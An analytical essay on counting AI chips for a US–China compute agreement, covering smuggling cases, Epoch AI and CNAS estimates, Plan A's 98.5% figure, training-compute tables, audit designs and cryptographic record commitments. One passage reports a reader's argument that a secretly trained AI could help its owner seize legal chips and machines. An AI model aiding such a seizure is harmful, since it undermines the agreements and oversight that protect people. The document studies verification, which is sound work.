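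The servers were harder to trace once they left Singapore. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that in March 2025, Singapore's law minister said Malaysia was their last known destination and that his government had "no visibility beyond our borders". In November 2026, the home ministry said police could not rely only on the declarations companies made in Singapore, and had to compare them with records from the countries the servers came from and went to.

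That comparison ran into difficulties with a supplier, Supermicro. The ministry complained that Supermicro had given limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities since September 2025 had brought little help, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Supermicro says it has engaged with all requests from Singapore. It also denies that Megaspeed, which the same wider investigation covers, was ever its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*.

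### TSMC: the right number under the wrong name

The fourth case began at the manufacturer, TSMC, which says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B. A source told The Japan Times (2024) that TechInsights informed TSMC before publishing its finding, and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC had also received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor. It is unclear how much TSMC had worked out before TechInsights contacted it.

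TSMC matched the chip to a design from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to the company, according to PhoneArena. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denies any link to Huawei. Reuters later cited two unnamed people who said Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. In November 2024, the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending its Chinese customers advanced chips that could be used for AI.

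Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The headline calls them chips, but Huawei's newer 910C uses two dies per chip, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs. That is still more than the highest estimate of Huawei's chip production for all of 2025.

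TSMC's wafer log could have been accurate except for the customer's identity. To catch that error, TSMC would have had to examine the chip design. It could have compared the design with Huawei's original Ascend 910, which it had manufactured and which the ordered chip reportedly resembled closely. An agreement between states would need to permit this comparison even where a customer's contract forbids it, perhaps by using software that reports only close matches.

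Inspectors could also catch a false customer by comparing its stock with its supplier's records. If TSMC recorded 2 million dies for Sophgo, inspectors could ask Sophgo to show them the dies or the finished chips. If Sophgo no longer had them, it would have to name the next holder. This would work even if nobody at TSMC had recognised the design, provided inspectors could visit Sophgo in China.

Payments would have been a weaker clue. According to TechSpot, TSMC faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion, and the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the forbidden transactions. If that fine was the maximum, the transactions were worth a little over $500 million, or about $250 per die. An order at that price would look quite ordinary for a chip designer, whereas a million finished AI chips would cost billions.

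The dies also remained in use long after TSMC cut off Sophgo. In October 2025, TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C and again found TSMC dies, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). If a state's first-day declaration listed only finished chips, it would leave out such components, and the state could assemble them into chips after the agreement began.

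### What C4ADS found without inspecting anything

The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese government records were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They were part of larger contracts that went through companies without the usual credentials, so a search of only contract titles, or only known Nvidia dealers, would probably have missed them.

The 50 shipments C4ADS traced through Southeast Asia and India averaged $268,000, close to the price of one eight-chip H100 server. Together they were worth $13.4 million. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that 38 times as much went to China in about three weeks. C4ADS could not have found servers shipped in unmarked boxes with a vague description on the customs form.

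Trade data were more complete for the legal part of a journey. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports appeared in the records because importing the hardware to Southeast Asia was lawful and the company did not hide it. C4ADS used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's ultimate ownership, which was complicated and included owners who may have ties to China. Auditors can use such findings to decide which buyers to look at first, but they would still need to count the chips to find out whether any had left.

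### If a state were the deceiver

In these cases, at least one government was trying to find the chips. Singapore could raid offices, and US prosecutors had surveillance footage of the broker at work. A state hiding chips from inspectors would use such powers to conceal them. It could order customs officers, datacenter operators and carriers to keep the same false figures. It could also withhold camera footage and pay for better replicas than a smuggler could afford. Inspectors would therefore rely more on foreign suppliers' records and on tests that the state could not prepare for.

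If China had agreed to a limit and wanted to exceed it, public records would probably reveal less than they do now, because officials would have strong reason to keep the purchases out of them. The searches by C4ADS and Bloomberg worked partly because buyers had little need to hide their purchases within China. Chinese law doesn't bar local vendors from selling restricted Nvidia chips, GZERO Media notes, so universities could buy them through public contracts and a firm could use a rack as security for a loan.

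The inspected state would also have agreed to let inspectors see its records, which no one in these cases had done. The verifier could require an answer from a company in Gigabyte's position, and police in Singapore's position would not have to wait for voluntary help from abroad. The agreement would have to cover the countries where the server makers keep their records, as well as the two states that wanted the limit. It would also need deadlines, because checks in these cases came late. Supermicro's August 2025 audit came months after the alleged shipments, and TechInsights found TSMC's die in a product Huawei was already making.

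An audit would also place the burden of proof on the inspected state, which would remain accountable for missing chips until it produced them or explained where they had gone. In a criminal case, a court has to establish who lied and what they knew. Singapore's police did not charge Megaspeed's former director because they found insufficient evidence that she had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases or committed related offences. A verifier could report that chips were missing without establishing who lied or what they knew.

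## How many chips could escape the count, and how many would matter?

Smuggling is the best available evidence of how many AI chips can go untracked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's.

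An audit might still count these chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so many probably run in ordinary company datacenters, and the Chinese government could declare them. The estimate is therefore of how many chips the American export system lost, which may differ from the number a state could hide from inspectors. But if China left the chips out of its first-day declaration, auditors could use sellers' records to trace them only to the front companies that bought them abroad.

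### Counting from both ends of the smuggling route

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at each point separately, because the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI's first estimate adds up alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so almost 90% of the total depends on two cases. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, so Epoch AI allows for any number between zero and 50,000. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors specify $510 million worth of servers diverted to China, but they also allege that most of the servers went there. Epoch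 AI therefore assumes that servers worth $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion were diverted.

Epoch AI then corrected for false reports and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form, the calculation is

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light.

With the midpoints of the ranges for the two large cases, the alleged total falls to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median assumption is that reports are 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling came to light, the true total would be

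153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000.

Epoch AI's own median for this method is about 530,000, because it repeated the calculation many times with randomly drawn values instead of using midpoints.

The total depends far more on the share that came to light than on anything else in the formula. A share of 10% gives a total of 1.53 million, while 80% gives 191,000. These results span nearly all of Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Yet the share is largely a guess, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives the share's upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote.

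The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where journalists have interviewed sellers and seen contracts. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another an order of 2,000. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, assuming 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller.

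For example, 75 sellers with 1,500 chips each would sell 112,500 a year. Some users bypass these sellers and import chips through their own shell companies, so the total would be higher. If sellers handle 82% of the trade, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total would be 112,500 ÷ 0.82, or about 137,000 chips. The full calculation, which also covers 2025 and allows for a few very large sellers, gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

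Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the first. The combined range is narrower than either original range, but averaging reduces uncertainty this much only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Several brokers appear in both lists of cases, and both methods rely on much of the same reporting, so the published range is probably too narrow.

### Why the CNAS figure looks so much lower

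CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median is about a fifth of Epoch AI's 660,000, but it covers only one year and counts chips of any model equally. Epoch AI compares its yearly estimates with those of CNAS and the publication ChinaTalk, whose analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

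| Year | Estimate by | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is 24% higher than CNAS's. The gap widens to 54% when measured in H100-equivalents, because CNAS assumed that a larger share of the smuggled chips were A100s, the weaker generation before the H100.

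The estimates are fairly close, but they do not confirm each other, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its market estimate on CNAS's work. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and in the other, working cloud companies buy large numbers directly and send some to China.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers with access to the same chips could both have advertised them, and large buyers had no need to use a public marketplace.

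### Where Plan A's 98.5% comes from

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, is much more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A is the group's name for a deal between the two countries to slow AI development, described in its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. The group presents the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction.

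The group's supplement on covert projects approaches the question from the other side, by estimating how many chips China could divert before the deal began. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.
2. Most are in enormous datacenters, and customer records lead investigators to most of the others.
3. China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, while the United States competently carries out the policies that Plan A recommends.
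4. China obtains between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group is 80% confident in this range.

The 98.5% figure appears to correspond to the pessimistic end of the range, where 1.4% would be missing and 98.6% accounted for. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75% of the stock, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project has only about 500,000, or 0.25%.

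These percentages depend heavily on how fast the world's chip stock grows. Growth from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later means doubling about every 11 months. By then, the 660,000 already smuggled would be 0.3% of the stock, down from about 3% in 2025. If the deal had started at the end of 2025, the smuggled chips could have exceeded the 1.5% allowance before China diverted any more for a secret project.

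At this growth rate, companies would have sold more than half of all the chips in existence at the time of a deal during the year before it. A one-year diversion programme could therefore draw on most of the world's stock, and better tracking of new sales would make a large difference even if older records were poor.

The 98.5% figure assumes competent American enforcement, so it describes what the US agency responsible for export controls and its partners might achieve after a large improvement. Epoch AI's median estimate is that only about a quarter of past smuggling came to light. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the agency's annual enforcement budget is $55 million.

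*Introducing Plan A* describes the 98.5% as a share of China's chips, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world total. If it still had a tenth in 2029, its stock would be 20 million, and 1.5% of the world's chips would be 3 million, or 15% of China's own. Auditors would be more likely to notice a gap of that size in China's national balance, but if they missed it, they could not claim to have located 98.5% of China's chips.

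### Objections to the estimate

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman disputes the claim that Plan A's verification would work without trust. He argues that the two governments would still have to trust each other's first declarations of computing power, the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the rules for classifying chips. He also doubts that they could cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years. He notes that the project's own assessment of verification tools lists core work on physical inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring as behind schedule or not started.

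Friedman's point about tools applies more to monitoring what chips are doing than to counting them. Inspectors could open servers and auditors could compare ledgers without new equipment, though training enough inspectors and auditors in three years would be difficult. His point about first declarations is harder to answer, because sellers' records are a weak check on chips that passed through front companies or, like Huawei's, never left the country where they were made.

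The AI Futures Project concedes some of this uncertainty. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and the group has asked other researchers to improve the analysis. It still considers detection likely. In a discussion of the scenario, one member said that someone would very probably discover a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, even without the lie detectors and other new technology the scenario predicts.

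The group does not think hidden chips are the greatest threat to the deal. It estimates a roughly 10% chance that a secret project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It puts the chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at 48%, according to Friedman. Both figures come from the group's models, so their accuracy depends on its assumptions about enforcement and AI progress.

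### What the missing chips could train

A percentage does not show whether the missing chips would be dangerous. One way to find out is to calculate how much training they could do:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, half its 8-bit rate. Training runs typically achieve only part of this speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. If 100,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak for 90 days, they would perform

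100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The table applies the same assumptions to several possible gaps.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Operations in 90 days | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Unaccounted-for chips in the worked example | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | Round number | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 | 9.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
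| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for chips smuggled to China | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 3,000,000 | 1.5% of the projected stock in 2029 | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch AI has estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. On these assumptions, the 15,000 chips missing in the worked example could repeat GPT-4's training in about 40 days, and 100,000 chips could repeat Grok 4's in under five months.

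Leading developers seldom publish these figures for their newest models. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, as Epoch AI found in earlier years, they would reach roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. A secret project with 300,000 H100-equivalents would need about 13 months to match one of them. A 1.5% gap in the count of the 2025 stock would therefore not prevent a state from training a model close to the leading ones, but the run would take longer and occupy all the uncounted chips.

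In practice, the project would probably take longer, because developers also use many chips for experiments before the main run. A state that split the chips among small sites to avoid detection would also lose speed in the links between them. If this cut the chips' speed from 40% to 20% of their peak, every run would take twice as long. At 5,000 H100s per site, 300,000 would need 60 hidden datacenters and about 360 megawatts of power. Three million would need 600 sites and 3,600 megawatts, although newer chips would reduce both numbers. A state might therefore divert more chips than it could secretly use.

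### How large a gap an agreement could tolerate

The acceptable number of missing chips depends on what the agreement limits. If it bans training runs above a certain size, the largest tolerable gap is

limit on operations ÷ operations one chip can perform before the verifier finds it.

Under the same assumptions as before, these numbers of H100s would be enough to reach various limits.

| Limit on one training run | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
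|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 79,000 |
| 10²⁸ operations | 3,200,000 | 790,000 |

If a verifier missed 300,000 chips, they would need more than two years to exceed a limit of 10²⁸ operations, but less than ten days to exceed a limit of 10²⁶. Counting chips could not realistically enforce a limit of 10²⁴ on its own, because the 80 H100s needed to exceed it fit in ten servers. Tips and surprise inspections can help even if they do not improve the count. As the table shows, if they cut the time a secret site can run from a year to 90 days, the verifier can tolerate four times as many missing chips.

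A cap on each country's total computing power can tolerate more uncounted chips if its purpose is to keep the two sides roughly equal. If both could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, a state with 300,000 extra would have 1.5% more than its rival. That would give it little commercial advantage, though it could use the extra chips for work that inspectors would not allow at declared sites.

The same number of hidden chips would matter more if governments had shut down AI development. Discussing the group's scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 secret chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, where both countries have powerful legal AI systems, but might give a real one during a shutdown. A small project could then slowly improve its methods while no one else made progress.

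One reader disagreed, arguing that if governments had dismantled their chip factories, they would see a secret AI project as so serious a threat that few states would risk one. Attempts to turn a secretly trained AI into military power would also be conspicuous in a world without advanced computers and robots. Under Plan A, the reader argued, a secret AI could help its owner seize part of a huge existing stock of legal chips and machines. The disagreement is partly about what an advanced AI could do with a small amount of hardware, which cannot be resolved by counting chips.

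### Ageing, algorithms and new chips

Hidden chips wear out, but estimates of how fast differ greatly. The reader who thought few states would risk a secret project during a shutdown also believed that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. At the American supercomputing centre mentioned in the section on inspections, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 96% of a hidden stock would still work after ten years. If 20% of the remaining chips failed each year, a third of the stock would still work after five years and 11% after ten.

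Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model. In the shutdown that the member of the AI Futures Project described, a secret project might make its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient over about ten years. The table shows how many chips running today's algorithms would be equivalent to what an initial stock of 100,000 could do after those ten years.

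| Chips failing each year | Algorithms 10 times more efficient | Algorithms 100 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 960,000 | 9,600,000 |
| 20% | 110,000 | 1,100,000 |

With frequent failures and a tenfold gain in efficiency, the two effects almost cancel out. In the other three cases, the hidden stock becomes more dangerous even though no one has added chips. A limit stated in operations, and the tolerable number of missing chips, would therefore have to fall over time. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that an agreement of this kind would become impossible once university-grade hardware was enough to train a dangerous AI. It gives this as one reason to finish, within a few decades, the work that the deal is meant to allow.

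Secret projects could also use other people's discoveries. Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research, and several readers objected that this would give secret projects new algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that it wants legal AI to improve mostly through more chips, so that less of the progress can leak. That would keep a secret project behind its legal competitors, but only if regulators could slow research into better algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a chip factory.

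The essay's estimate that the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage also depends on this. One reader asked why the secret project in the scenario needs over ten years to make the progress that the leading companies had been about to make in one year. The project behind the essay replied that computing power drives progress, and that the world had about 200 million H100-equivalents, half of them in AI research, while the secret project had 500,000. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with 1/200 of the research chips would need 200 years to repeat one year of the world's work. So the estimate of a little over a decade already assumes that extra chips have sharply diminishing returns, that many ideas leak, or both. A single unexpected discovery could shorten that time further.

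All these calculations assume the hidden stock receives no new chips. If a fab secretly processed the 1,000 wafers from the earlier example every month, it would make 300,000 working dies a year at a yield of 40%. Even if each die were half as fast as an H100, two years of production would equal 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The state would also need enough undeclared memory and packaging capacity.

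A much smaller supply could keep the hidden stock from shrinking. If 20% of 100,000 secret chips failed every year, 20,000 replacements a year would keep the stock at 100,000. At 400,000 chips produced a month, those replacements would be about 0.4% of annual output.

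## Who would run the audit, and what would have to be disclosed?

Auditors can use sellers' records to find undeclared AI chips only if they have the right to read them, and someone must be able to act on the discrepancies they find. Researchers have proposed very different institutions for these jobs.

### Four designs

The simplest option is a register of AI chips kept by an international non-profit organisation. The maker would enter each new chip under a hard-to-forge identifier. Buyer and seller would both confirm a sale within about a week, because a seller acting alone could claim to have passed on chips that it still had. Cloud companies would enter rentals too, and owners would report chips that broke or went missing. If a chip went to someone unlikely to train a dangerous model, such as a person buying one graphics card to play games, the register would record the sale and stop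 tracking the chip.

A non-profit has no police powers, so it needs another way to make companies cooperate. One idea is a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price. The maker would pay it, and later owners would get it back over five years as long as their entries were correct. For a $30,000 chip, that is $1,500, returned at $300 a year. This might keep an ordinary company honest, but a government that hid 100,000 chips would lose at most $150 million, far less than the billions Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating government to spend.

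*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, relies on governments. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Countries would have to report their chips and accept challenge inspections, which are visits to places another country finds suspicious. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence services to check each other.

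The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Its threshold for declaring a cluster is correspondingly low, at 16 H100-equivalents, or two eight-chip servers. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would pass the approval limit in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban. The low threshold also means more paperwork, since the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could form at most 4,000 clusters of 5,000, but 1.25 million clusters of 16. Most chips are in much larger clusters, so the actual number of clusters to declare would be far lower, but some universities and start-ups would have to file.

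Plan A, the deal recommended by the AI Futures Project, depends on mutual audits. As *Introducing Plan A* describes it, the American and Chinese governments would tell chip makers to supply only licensed customers. They would then move nearly all existing chips into licensed datacenters and send auditors into each other's factories and datacenters. Other countries could join, accepting little say over the rules in exchange for datacenters on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies that buy chips would need permission to resell them, and companies that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs.

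Baker and colleagues don't propose a particular institution to run the audit. They describe six largely independent ways to verify how states use AI chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Counting chips is a further check that helps show whether any are outside the monitored datacenters. An error in the count is less serious under this scheme, because an engineer or an intelligence agency might still reveal a hidden site.

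| | Non-profit register | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Makers, buyers, sellers and cloud companies | Governments | Factories, buyers and datacenters | States and datacenter operators |
| Who checks | Register staff and national regulators, using random samples | Technical body and national intelligence | American and Chinese auditors | Other states, using devices and staff reports |
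| Smallest cluster covered | No minimum, but low-risk buyers drop out | 16 H100-equivalents | Any datacenter with AI chips | Thousands of chips |
| Who sees the data | Everyone, by default | Technical body | Both governments, with some training data public | As few people as possible |
| Possible response to a discrepancy | Lost deposit, fines, no more chips | Challenge inspection, sanctions, disruption of the project | Inspection and, eventually, a remote halt of the chips | Further checks by other methods |

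Suppose auditors find that sellers' books list 12,000 chips China has not declared. Under Plan A, American auditors would report this to their own government, which could respond at once but might struggle to convince anyone else. A finding by an international body would be harder to dismiss as an American accusation. But if MIRI's executive council had only two members and both had to agree, the accused state could block a response.

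The countries between the United States and China in the supply chain would also want a say. Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia hold many of the records, and Plan A would have them open their companies' records while giving them little influence. A workable compromise might be for an international staff to collect and match the records, with American and Chinese members who can all see the results. Each government could then draw its own conclusions without waiting for a vote.

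### What companies and governments would want to hide

Customer lists are commercially valuable, and delivery dates can reveal an AI company's plans. A competitor that saw 100,000 new chips arriving at one site in March could guess when the next large training run would start. Server makers also promise their customers confidentiality, and Gigabyte would not say who bought the rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai.

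Prices are easier to protect because auditors mainly need quantities. A company could cover the price column before handing over an invoice. But this would remove a useful clue, because a server listed as ordinary but priced unusually high may contain AI chips. Auditors might therefore ask to see the prices on a small random sample of invoices.

Yields are harder to hide, because auditors need them to calculate how many chips a fab should have made. Yields also reveal the fab's costs. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, with 63 H100-sized dies on each, a working die costs about $530 if the yield is 60% and about $400 if it is 80%. A customer who knew the yield could bargain for a better price. SMIC's yields are also politically sensitive, because they would help the US government judge how well its controls on chip-making equipment are working.

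Military and intelligence agencies would want to hide where their chips are and how many they have. The audit is meant to establish those same facts, so redacting parts of documents would not solve the problem.

Chinese owners of smuggled chips have a different reason not to report them. An entry in the national declaration could become evidence against the supplier and lead the United States to blacklist the buyer. If owners left these chips out, the declared first-day stock might be too low by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, even if the Chinese government had no secret project. The two governments could agree not to use declarations for export enforcement, but this would be awkward for Washington because it would be promising to overlook some of the trade its prosecutors are trying to stop.

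### Ways to show auditors less

With confidential filing, companies give their records to the verifier, whose staff may not pass them on. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can read it. The same rule would suit companies' yield logs and customer lists. There would then be no central archive of these records to steal, although inspectors could still remember what they read.

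Another option is to hire accountants whom both sides accept. They would read the seller's and buyer's ledgers and report only the result. In the earlier example, they would say that 12,000 chips had no matching purchase and identify those shipments. Neither government would learn who had bought the other 300,000.

China and the United States have already settled one dispute about access to confidential business papers. For more than a decade, China refused to let American regulators inspect the work of accountants who audited Chinese companies listed in New York. Under a 2020 US law, those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 the two sides reached an agreement, and American inspectors went to Hong Kong to examine papers from two accounting firms. In December the US regulator said it had received complete access. China gave way when its companies had a lot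 to lose, which suggests that it would also need a strong incentive to accept a chip audit. But the papers concerned company accounts, and opening the records of a military datacenter would be a much larger concession.

Accountants can't tell a working chip from a replica, so inspectors would still have to visit. The chemical weapons treaty allows an inspected state to cover sensitive equipment, switch off screens and let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. A datacenter operator could cover its network cabling and open only the racks the inspectors picked. It could also bring the chosen servers to a room near the entrance to hide the layout of the halls. It would have to bring them quickly, perhaps within an hour, so that it couldn't fetch servers from another site.

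Some military sites would probably stay closed. An agreement could allow each side a fixed number of chips there, but the other side would have to assume they were all being used for prohibited training. With an allowance of 10,000 H100s, a country could exceed MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but would need almost eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁷. A small exemption for military sites could therefore work with a high training limit, but would make a low one meaningless.

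### Fixing a record now and opening it later

Companies may refuse to show their records until an agreement exists, and they could alter the records before then. A cryptographic hash, the kind of short code that Cankaya suggests TSMC calculate from its archive, can guard against this. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code.

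Suppose a server maker writes this record on 1 March 2027:

shipment 417; buyer 93; 1,000 servers; 8,000 chips; random number 5820…

The company calculates the code and gives it to the American and Chinese governments, who can't learn the buyer or the quantity from it. Two years later, auditors ask to see the record. The company gives them the record and the random number, and they calculate the code again. The codes below are invented and shortened, since real ones often have 64 characters.

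| Record shown in 2029 | Code given in 2027 | Code calculated in 2029 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 chips | 7f3a 91c2 | 7f3a 91c2 | Same record |
| 7,200 chips | 7f3a 91c2 | e05b 4d18 | Altered record |

The random number stops the governments from guessing the contents. If the record contained only one of 500 buyers, a quantity up to 10,000 and a date within one year, there would be 500 × 10,000 × 365, or about 1.8 billion, possible records. A computer that tried 10 million a second could try them all in about three minutes. A long random number makes the search infeasible, as long as the company keeps the number secret until it opens the record.

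A matching code proves that the company hasn't changed the record since 2027, but not that the record was true. If the company shipped 8,800 chips and wrote 8,000, the code would still match two years later, and the auditors would need the buyer's books or a physical count to find the other 800. A company could also avoid opening a record by claiming to have lost the file or the random number, so the agreement would have to treat a record that nobody can open as a discrepancy.

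Hashes still make lying harder, because a liar has to choose a false figure before knowing what others will report. All parties could exchange hashes of their complete declarations on an agreed day, then reveal the declarations the next day. Nobody could copy another party's figures, and the parties would not need a neutral third party to hold the declarations until they were revealed.

Companies would not have to disclose all their records either. To disclose one of a million records using Cankaya's tree of codes, a company would show that record and 20 codes from the tree. The auditors could check a random sample without seeing the rest.

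Auditors could compare some records without reading them. If a seller and a buyer used the same random number for a shipment, the codes computed from their records would match whenever the records did. But the records would have to be identical to the character. A harmless difference of the kind that causes problems for the IAEA, such as a renamed batch, would produce a mismatch, and somebody would have to open both records to find out why. Countries would need a common format before this method could save any work.

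### Publishing the records or filing them confidentially

Many more people would check a public register. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the rack in Shanghai. If ownership records were public too, a journalist who found a serial number in China could look up the registered owner and ask how the chip got there. Organisations such as Epoch AI could compare the register with company accounts. Nobody would have to guard the data against leaks, and citizens could check their own government's claims.

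Publishing the addresses of buildings that hold AI chips would give thieves and foreign armies information they might not otherwise have. Supporters of openness point out that the IAEA already publishes the locations of nuclear power reactors, but a reactor is easy to see from the air, unlike a few thousand chips in an ordinary building.

A public register would also let a cheating government see the sellers' figures before it filed its own, so confidential filing is better for the count itself.

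Governments could still publish totals by country and chip model once both sides had filed, along with a code computed from the full register. Outsiders could then spot implausible totals, and auditors could later use the code to check whether anyone had changed the underlying records. Even totals can reveal company secrets, since a figure for Chinese production would consist largely of Huawei's chips. Publishing that figure a year late would reduce the commercial harm but also make it less useful to outsiders.

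### The surveillance objection

After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics called its rules for chips, including registration, an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of Plan A's text, replied by comparing the rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter sales to patients in a database that doctors can read. He argues that the drug rules annoy doctors and patients but have not made the United States a dictatorship.

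Alexander expects chip regulation to affect far fewer people, because it would apply mainly to large companies. His rough guess is that it would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in regulatory annoyance, though the chip expert he consulted thought the starting point would be the 20th. He also guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent. Since the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, a 3% increase would delay that fall by about a month.

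Phones and laptops would stay outside the register. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments might have to limit it or require chips that can't train AI. Alexander accepts that these restrictions would be a real drawback, and that Plan A's separate ban on training new models whose weights anyone can download would reduce freedom.

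His comparison works well for an audit that records which company owns a chip and where it is. A prescription database contains more personal information than such an audit would. But some designs go further than an audit requires. A register of rentals could show which researchers or political groups were using large amounts of computing power, even when the chips had not moved. Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips remotely, and a pharmacy inspector has no comparable power. An agreement to count chips could leave out both the rental register and the remote halt, unless it also limited how much computing power each country's companies could rent abroad.

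### The fear that inspectors would spy

Espionage is a more serious objection. MIRI's draft lists possible leaks of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks of verification. Governments have abused inspections before. In 1999, American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations teams looking for banned weapons in Iraq. Inspectors in a datacenter could plant a device, photograph a new network design or try to recruit an engineer.

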